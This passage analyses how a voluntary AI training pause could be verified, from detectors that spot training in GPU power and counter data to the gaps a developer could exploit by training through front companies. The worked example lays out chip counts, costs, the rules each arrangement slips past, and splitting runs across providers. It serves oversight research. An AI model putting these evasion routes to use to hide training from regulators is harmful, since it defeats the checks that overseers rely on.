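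When a cluster runs inference for many users, requests arrive at different times and the serving software adds them to the batch or removes them at every step, so the power draw varies without a regular rhythm. Inference also has no backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. A cluster that serves users exchanges data with them all day, while one that is pre-training mostly communicates internally and saves a copy of the model from time to time.

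### How well detectors have worked

Computing centers were interested in recognizing workloads before regulators were, because it could help them use their machines more efficiently. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), researchers ran 3,430 jobs with known neural networks on a cluster of 448 Nvidia V100 chips. They recorded seven measurements from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use. A program then had to use about 60 seconds of this data to identify which of 26 kinds of network was running.

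The best program was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It was right 93 percent of the time on data from the middle of a job but only 82 percent on data from the start, perhaps because different jobs load their data in similar ways. All the jobs were training jobs, so the experiment did not test whether a provider could distinguish training from inference.

Rahman and Tajdari tested this by recording 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The researchers read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second and gave a random forest 30 seconds of readings at a time.

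The method correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2 percent of cases. It detected 98.9 percent of training cases and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Its reported accuracy on ordinary workloads was perfect, which is hard to reconcile with that false alarm rate unless the two figures count different things. Training on several GPUs was easier to recognize than training on one, which is encouraging for larger clusters, but the largest test used only eight GPUs.

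Counters help only if the provider can trust their readings, which is harder when the customer controls the operating system. A sensor outside the machine avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

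The weight update was especially recognizable because the chip draws less power during it than during the rest of the training step, and inference has no equivalent. However, Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, and a five-second recording of somebody else's job might not contain one. Their models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

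Putting a probe on every chip in a large data center would be expensive, so Kimpson and colleagues looked for the training rhythm in readings from a meter for the whole building. But the rhythm drifts, because when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested, every other chip has to wait. In their simulations, a test that searched for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted by around 0.4 cycles per second.

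One proposed method divides a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs at every level of drift tested, with false alarms in 1 percent of the cases without a large training run. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 percent with one reading a second. An ordinary billing meter that records a total every few minutes would therefore not work for this method.

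The results are impressive, but every power record was synthetic. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier work based on published measurements. They had to build the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real data. The false alarm rate depends on real inference resembling that model, so it is the less reliable of their two main figures.

Each of these teams evaluated its own detector, and none reports a test by outsiders or on a frontier-scale cluster. The largest cluster, at MIT, had 448 chips that are now several generations old. Rahman and Tajdari have released their code, and Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings, so independent researchers could at least check the small-scale results. A cloud company could do a much better test by running a detector on a few thousand chips rented by customers who had agreed to say what they were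 using them for.

### Mistakes that need no deception

Rahman and Tajdari disguised nearly half of their training runs. Their study, like the two power studies, suggests that disguise can make training harder to detect but often slows it or wastes computing power. Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them.

Reinforcement learning (RL), which OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026, is the most important type of training to identify under a pause. If most of the chips in an RL run spend most of their time generating attempts, most of the signals will look like inference. Some RL systems also let the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run at different paces, which makes their activity less synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues exclude asynchronous training.

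The other experiments don't fill this gap. Gargiulo and Kulp trained their models only by ordinary fine-tuning and variations on it, and the main categories of ordinary training in Rahman and Tajdari's data don't include reinforcement learning. The high accuracy in these experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how often a provider would notice the work that a developer is most likely to have paused.

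Detectors can recognize fine-tuning as training, but a narrow pause may allow it. The same is true of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. Producing the answers is inference, and training the small model may take very little computing power. A provider can learn from an alarm that some training is going on, but not whether it exceeds a threshold. The bill gives only an upper limit on the computing power used for training, because the customer may be using most of the chips for something else.

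*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may not remain a reliable boundary for regulation as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models gain more from extra computation while answering. If a developer could improve its system substantially through inference, it could keep a promise not to train and still do much of what a pause on training was meant to stop, even if regulators could detect training perfectly.

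Many customers use one cluster for several purposes, and may serve users during the day and train at night, or do both at once on different machines. Short recordings from individual chips should still identify training fairly well. A meter for the whole building measures only total power, though in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations this was enough to detect a training run that used a fifth of the AI power. If the building has 30 tenants, the provider would know that one of them was probably training, but would need separate meters to find out which.

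Some inference also looks like training. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents doesn't have to wait for user requests, so it can process the documents in large, regular batches. Kimpson and colleagues expect that such work could set off their detector, as could servers that only process users' prompts before other machines generate the answers. The chip's power management can add another regular cycle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that both training and inference benefit from splitting work across the chips in a server, so traffic between those chips may not distinguish training from inference either.

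A classifier can work on an Nvidia GPU model it wasn't built with if its data covers enough other models. When Rahman and Tajdari built one with data from a single consumer GPU, it was often wrong more than half the time on data center GPUs. When they used eight of their nine GPU models, the classifier was at least 99 percent accurate on the ninth. But they tested no Google or Amazon chips, and Anthropic rents mainly from those two companies. Providers would also have to update their detectors as training software changes, since the length of a training step depends on the size of the model and how the software divides the work.

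When a training run is split among several providers, each may be able to recognize its part as training, but none can tell how large the whole run is. The number of chips is then a misleading signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as a weak way to recognize training under a treaty, where one party could split a large job into pieces that look harmless. Adding up the pieces would require the kind of record-sharing between providers that Egan and Heim proposed.

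No physical signal shows whose model a customer is training. A front company working for a paused developer uses the same kinds of chips in the same way as a start-up training its own model. If the front company tells the provider that it is training a model, even a perfect detector of training workloads will only confirm what the provider already knows. Such a detector is useful mainly when a customer has said it will not train models, or when the law requires approval for a large run and the customer has none.

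### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Take a hypothetical 10,000 large rentals whose customers have told their providers that they won't be training, five of which are secretly being used to train models for a paused developer. A detector that catches 95 percent of hidden runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent rentals would raise about 100 false alarms while catching about five hidden runs.

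The detector will flag 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 of the hidden runs on average, and 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 innocent customers. The probability that a flagged customer is really hiding a run is therefore

4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 99.95) ≈ 4.5 percent.

About 21 of every 22 customers the detector flags are innocent. A provider that cut off everyone it flagged would lose about 100 honest customers to stop five dishonest ones, and a regulator that treated each flag as proof would soon lose credibility.

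The false alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent would find an average of 0.25 more training runs. Reducing false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would mean about 90 fewer innocent customers are flagged. At the 3.06 percent rate in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, there would be about 306 false alarms.

That last comparison understates the problem, because the reported figure applies to 30 seconds of readings, not to a whole rental. A day contains 2,880 such periods. If the errors were spread evenly, a customer who never trained anything would set off the detector about 88 times a day. The provider therefore has to combine results from many periods before it raises an alarm.

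Kimpson and colleagues describe a test that adds up evidence across five-minute periods and raises an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely without a large training run. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, or 0.15 percent. But the calculation assumes that errors in different periods are independent. A company that processes documents in batches every night may look like a training customer each time, and measuring it for longer will make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

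A second check should therefore use different evidence. The provider could start with its customer records. It can probably clear a hospital that has analyzed scans on the same chips for two years, but a new consultancy with one large contract and no explanation for its funding deserves more questions. Suppose this review clears 95 percent of the innocent customers and wrongly clears 10 percent of those with hidden runs. The table shows the effect in this case and in a less favorable one.

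| Method | Innocent customers still flagged | Hidden runs still flagged | Share of flagged customers hiding a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 100 | 4.8 | 4.5% |
| Detector with 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 4.8 | 32% |
| 1% detector, then customer records | 5 | 4.3 | 46% |
| The same, if the records wrongly clear half the hidden runs | 5 | 2.4 | 32% |

The last row may be more realistic, because many agents in the shell-company experiments asked for little identification. The customers whose hidden runs get past the first check may also be the best prepared for the second.

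An on-site audit would provide stronger evidence, and the records make it affordable by cutting the number of customers to visit from about 105 to fewer than 10. Auditors could ask to see the job that was running and the contract for it. They would also need to ask who will receive the trained model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data center as hashes, short codes calculated from the data. If an inspector later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. This could expose undeclared training, but the design is so far only an outline. It also would not identify the client if a front company declared the training accurately under its own name.

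### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to object to this kind of monitoring. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from a record of when it trains and on how many chips, and some providers compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and develops its own models. It must already know roughly how much computing power Anthropic uses, but it would learn more from detailed readings from the chips.

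Rahman and Tajdari reply that their counters preserve privacy, because nobody has to look at the model's weights, training data or run settings. That is true, but in the earlier MIT experiment, Tang and colleagues used similar measurements, taken about nine times a second, to tell 26 kinds of neural network apart. A provider that could do the same with its customers' latest designs might learn something they consider secret.

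Faster sensors are more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from computers to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, so an inspector wouldn't need the fastest sensor available. A building meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal still less about any one customer's model.

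Chips might eventually supply the necessary facts without revealing the raw measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests designing chips that issue signed certificates stating, for instance, the size of a workload or how many hours the chip was active. A regulator could use these certificates to check whether a workload exceeds a compute threshold. This would protect trade secrets better than sending power records to a government office, but it depends on new features that the chips already in data centers may not have. Hashed traffic records also conceal the data, but someone would still have to examine the declared work when a question arose.

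For existing data centers, the most practical safeguard is probably to limit who sees the readings. The provider could run a detector only on very large rentals, delete the readings soon afterward, and pass them to an independent auditor only after an alarm. Most customers would reveal little more than they do now, since providers already collect much of this information to keep their machines running. But with a 1 percent false alarm rate, about 100 innocent customers in the example would still have to explain themselves, and some would have to show an auditor work they had promised clients to keep confidential.

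## A worked example of a paused developer renting through front companies

Suppose a leading AI developer announces that it will not train for 90 days, then keeps training on chips rented through a front company. The number of chips affects which rules apply, which providers have room and who might notice, so this example considers two runs. In the large run, the developer trains a new model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. In the small run, it continues reinforcement learning (RL) on a model it already has, using 2,000 H100s.

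### How many chips, and at what price

If an H100 averages 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the large run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.53 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours.

Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so the developer needs about 32,500 H100s.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak performance. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40 to 70 percent for training leading models, so 40 percent is a cautious assumption for an experienced developer. Smaller teams often do worse. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21 percent in pre-training a language model. At that rate, the large run would need about 62,000 H100s.

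Rental prices rose during 2026. In May, SemiAnalysis's index for one-year H100 rentals was $2.65 an hour, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. By August, H100s rented for $2 to $3 an hour and B200s for $5.50 to $5.80, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The table uses the August prices and assumes that both versions of the large run achieve 40 percent of peak performance.

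| Run | Chips for 90 days | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations on H100s | 32,500 | 70.2 million | $2 to $3 | $140 million to $211 million |
| 10²⁶ operations on B200s | 14,300 | 30.9 million | $5.50 to $5.80 | $170 million to $179 million |
| RL on H100s | 2,000 | 4.3 million | $2 to $3 | $8.6 million to $13 million |

The B200 totals may already be too low. Two October reports use price data from the same company, Ornn, but disagree on the increases since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 percent for the H100 and 120 percent for the B200, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 and 111 percent. Either way, the H100 would cost around $3. If the B200 had doubled from Silicon Data's January price of just under $5, the large run would cost about $300 million.

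Nvidia's results with a newer chip, the GB300, allow a check that doesn't depend on an assumed percentage. In a demonstration, 12,288 GB300s sustained 13 × 10¹⁸ operations per second while training a large model, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). At that speed, they would finish the large run in 89 days.

The size of the RL run is more of a guess, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many chips its paused RL was using. The EngGPT2 team used about 4,000 GPU-hours for everything after the main training stages, compared with 235,000 for pre-training. Crawford's *Lila Sciences and Anyscale Achieve 1M-Token Training with GLM-5.3-Flash* describes two companies training an existing model further on 64 B200s. 2,000 H100s is a lot by those standards, but far fewer than the 100,000 or more GPUs that OpenAI used for its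 largest run.

A cluster of about this size can also train a substantial model from scratch. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is training a 535-billion-parameter model on 792 Nvidia GPUs in 11 racks. The team expects training to take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Together, the 792 GPUs are roughly as fast as 1,800 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic.

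The front company might have to rent for much longer than 90 days. In early September, a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan per server per month, well above the going rate, to rent H100s for three months and found none available, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. If the front company had to sign for a year at $2.65 an hour, it would commit to about $755 million for the large run and $46 million for the RL run.

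### Room among the smaller clouds

The world has plenty of chips for either run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's 5 million are about a quarter of the total, which implies closer to 20 million. The five largest owners have 71 percent and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 4 to 5 million H100s for everyone else.

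The large run would use less than 1 percent of the remaining chips, and the RL run about one in 2,000. But the remainder includes chips that companies such as SpaceX own and use themselves, and most of the chips for rent already have customers. Nobody publishes how much spare capacity there is.

Few of the smaller clouds could host the large run alone. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 32,500 H100s need about 45 megawatts. That is 5 percent of the capacity of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, but one and a half times the 30 megawatts covered by Nscale's $3 billion of deals with Chinese customers. Measured AI reports that the largest single contracts in this market cover about 100,000 GPUs. A contract for a third as many would be one of the provider's major deals, and its executives would know about it.

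The RL run needs less than 3 megawatts, so it would fit in many more places. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the 84 GPU clouds they rated cover 95 percent of the market by volume. The other 125 on their list would then share about 5 percent. If the market has even 2 million chips, about 100,000 of them are spread across companies that most regulators have never heard of.

Published counts of resellers don't include their capacity. A reseller offering 32,500 H100s would also be one of its own supplier's biggest customers. The supplier would probably want to know who needed that many, and would have less reason to ask about 2,000.

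### Whether separate rentals could serve one run

A developer might divide the large run among several providers so that each saw only a modest contract. Public evidence suggests this is still hard at the necessary scale. Epoch AI found that, up to December 2025, the largest runs across weakly connected sites had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Even the top of that range is less than a hundredth of the large run.

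Later runs have not clearly exceeded it. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant 72B, a model that about 20 separate participants trained together, each with eight B200s. Training it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per word fragment of text.

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls a newer run the largest ever announced. The newer model has more parameters, but Macrocosmos used only 48 A100s, an older chip, in five data centers. Even at full speed for 90 days, those chips could have performed only about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

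These projects come from small companies with little hardware, so they don't show what a leading developer could do. Google DeepMind (2026) says its own system can use spare computing power wherever it is. An overseer shouldn't assume that a large hidden run is in one building, but a few large sites seem far more likely than hundreds of small ones. The RL run wouldn't need to be divided, since one medium-sized provider could host it.

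### Three versions under three sets of rules

Consider three ways of arranging the rental:

- **Domestic front.** An American developer pays an independent company in Ohio, which rents from an American cloud's data center in the United States.
- **Foreign front.** An American developer pays an independent company in Kuala Lumpur, which rents from an American cloud's data center in Malaysia.
- **Foreign developer.** A Chinese developer that has promised to pause pays the same kind of company in Kuala Lumpur, which rents from a Malaysian cloud.

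The table answers the four questions from the beginning for the 2024 proposal, the November 2026 rule and a domestic scheme, assuming that nobody lies. The domestic scheme is modeled on Egan and Heim's, with a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

| Version | Rule | Does it bind the provider? | Does it show who is behind the customer? | Does it show training? | Does anyone compare it with the pause? |
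|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic front | 2024 proposal | Yes, but with almost no duties for this customer | No | No | No |
| Domestic front | November 2026 rule | No | No | No | No |
| Domestic front | Domestic scheme | For the large run only | Owners yes, developer perhaps | Probably, for the large run | Only if the government adds this |
| Foreign front | 2024 proposal | Yes | Owners yes, developer no | Large run, if the provider knows of it | No |
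| Foreign front | November 2026 rule | Yes | Only links to restricted countries | No | No |
| Foreign front | Domestic scheme | For the large run only | Owners yes, developer perhaps | Probably, for the large run | Only if the government adds this |
| Foreign developer | 2024 proposal | No | No | No | No |
| Foreign developer | November 2026 rule | Yes, for both runs | Yes | Perhaps, in a license application | No |
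| Foreign developer | Domestic scheme | No | No | No | No |

The two government rules restrict the domestic front company least, because the 2024 proposal requires almost nothing of American customers and the November rule doesn't cover American data centers.

The domestic scheme would give the provider more information about the customer behind the large run, which is five times the scheme's threshold. A consultancy could hardly give an honest account of how it funded a $186 million contract without mentioning the developer. The RL run stays below the threshold even if all 2,000 chips run at full speed for 90 days. No customer check in the table would expose an American developer that continued RL through an American front company.

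The 2024 proposal is more useful if the front company moves to Kuala Lumpur, because the full checks and the training report apply to foreign customers. They would not apply if the provider signed the contract through a Malaysian subsidiary. Even if they did apply, the provider would file the report under the front company's name, so an official might learn that somebody was training a very large model in Malaysia without connecting this to the pause.

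The November rule also applies to that data center, but the front company could truthfully say it has no link to a restricted country without naming its American client.

For the Chinese developer, the November rule would do most of what an overseer wants. The large run is 43 times the threshold and the RL run is 2.6 times the threshold, so both would need a license. BIS would then know the developer's name, but it would not have to check whether the developer had promised to pause.

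A French developer using the same front company and cloud would reveal nothing under any of the three, because it is not from a restricted country and the provider is not American. The 2024 proposal would apply only if the Malaysian cloud were reselling an American provider's capacity, and a domestic scheme only if Malaysia adopted one.

### Payments and the size of the contract

The developer's money has to reach the provider, so the developer's accountants, the front and its bank each hold part of the evidence. The bank looks for money laundering and would not report a broken voluntary promise, which is not a crime. Even under the 2024 proposal, foreign customers' payment details would stay with the provider. No rule requires anyone to match the money leaving the developer with the money reaching the provider.

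The developer's own books are the best place to look, if an auditor is allowed to use them for this purpose. But even the large run would be a small expense. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2.65 an hour, the large run would cost about 0.4 percent of that and the RL run about 0.02 percent. The totals would look normal, so an auditor would need to ask what individual contractors had done for their money.

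The contract looks much bigger from the provider's side, unless the provider is very large. *The AI Infrastructure Stack*, an unsigned guide to the industry, puts CoreWeave's signed future business at $99.4 billion, with ten customers committed to at least $1 billion each. A $186 million contract would not stand out there, but at a company the size of Nscale in 2025, it would be more than five times the year's sales.

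A provider may tell investors that it has an unusually large customer, as Datasection and Nscale did, though neither named the customer. No current American rule requires a provider to tell the government that one domestic customer now accounts for most of its business.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. An official could see from these disclosures that a small operator was suddenly running 45 megawatts of chips, whoever the tenant was. But the official couldn't tell whether the tenant was training, and an extra 3 megawatts for the RL run would probably go unnoticed.

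According to National Law Review, the monthly reports that BIS receives under the November rule must name the parties' ultimate parents and "any additional end users". The reports cover chip deliveries, not later rentals.

### Logins, data and model weights

The front company's employees might operate the training run, but the developer would probably want its own researchers involved, especially in RL on its latest model. The provider can see which accounts connect to the cluster and from where, and the developer's security team can see which outside systems its employees use. If an overseer could compare these records, a match would be strong evidence that the developer was using the cluster.

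The 2024 proposal would require providers to log foreign customers' connections, and CERT-In already requires Indian providers to keep IP addresses. But neither requirement covers the developer's side, and the provider may see only the front company's network. An overseer would learn more by starting with the developer's records, which cover every provider it uses, including obscure ones.

Transfers of model weights are a particularly good signal for RL. The developer must copy its model to the rented chips to continue training it, and must get the improved version back to use it. A trillion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 2 terabytes. That is a small amount of traffic for a data center, so the provider would have little reason to notice the transfer. The developer has a much stronger reason to watch for such transfers, since its weights are among the most valuable things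 a thief could take.

The developer also moves training data, which in the large run may be far larger than the weights. But customers of every kind upload large datasets, and the provider can't tell who prepared them without looking inside.

No rule requires a developer to share records of where its weights have gone. The AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for some model weights came closest. An American developer might have had to apply for a license before sending such a model to Malaysia, but the government never enforced the requirement.

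This evidence would be more practical to collect than customer records from 209 clouds. METR and Redwood Research have already reviewed some of OpenAI's internal systems, though for a different purpose. Reviewers with similar access during a pause could ask for a list of every approved transfer of the latest model's weights. They would depend on the company for complete records, and those records might not include a transfer made outside the approved systems.

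### Lenders

If a provider borrowed to buy chips for the large run, its bank would probably find that the front had little income, and the bank might ask for a guarantee from whoever was really paying. That guarantee would be excellent evidence because it would name the developer.

*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten's advice to its clients, recommends that lenders add export-control checks to their credit assessments. It also suggests that data centers obtain written statements of what customers will use the chips for, including model training, and the right to audit and suspend those customers. These steps are not legally required, and they are aimed at Chinese customers. A lender could follow all of the advice and still have no reason to tell anyone about an American developer.

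Lenders are also less likely to see the RL run, because $11 million may be too small to need separate financing. A public offering can reveal a loan agreement, as happened with Nscale, but the provider chooses whether to sell shares.

### Idle clusters

If a developer pauses honestly, its training chips sit idle or switch to permitted work. The big clouds that rent to it can see some of this, because the cluster's power draw and traffic change. An overseer could use these readings to check whether training had stopped at known sites.

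An overseer could learn very little about a hidden training run elsewhere from a paused developer's idle chips. A developer that moved its training to a front company's cluster would leave its own chips just as idle as one that kept its promise to pause. The idle chips become useful evidence only when the overseer already suspects a particular rental, since a company with thousands of idle chips would have no ordinary reason to pay for more.

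Estimates of the developer's total computing power don't help either. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is almost 30 times the size of the large run and more than 450 times the size of the RL run, so the estimate would be the same with or without each run.

At present no American rule makes the developer or its cloud provider share utilization data with an overseer.

### Insiders

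Some of the developer's staff have to know about a hidden run, and the small run may need almost as many of them as the large one. Researchers have to prepare the training tasks, watch the results and decide what to do with the new model. Employees of the front or the provider might guess who the client is from the people they deal with. Much of what became public about the Tencent and ByteDance deals came from people with knowledge of them.

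Nobody has to report a broken voluntary pause, but some laws protect people who speak up. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It may not cover a contractor in Kuala Lumpur, or an employee who thinks the secret run is dishonest but not especially dangerous. The rewards Egan and Heim suggest could give people outside the company a reason to come forward.

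Insiders have a further advantage over banks and cloud providers. An engineer at the developer would know that the model was still training, whose model it was and what her employer had promised. But she could lose her job and perhaps valuable shares by telling anyone, and she may believe a manager who assures her that the pause doesn't cover this run.
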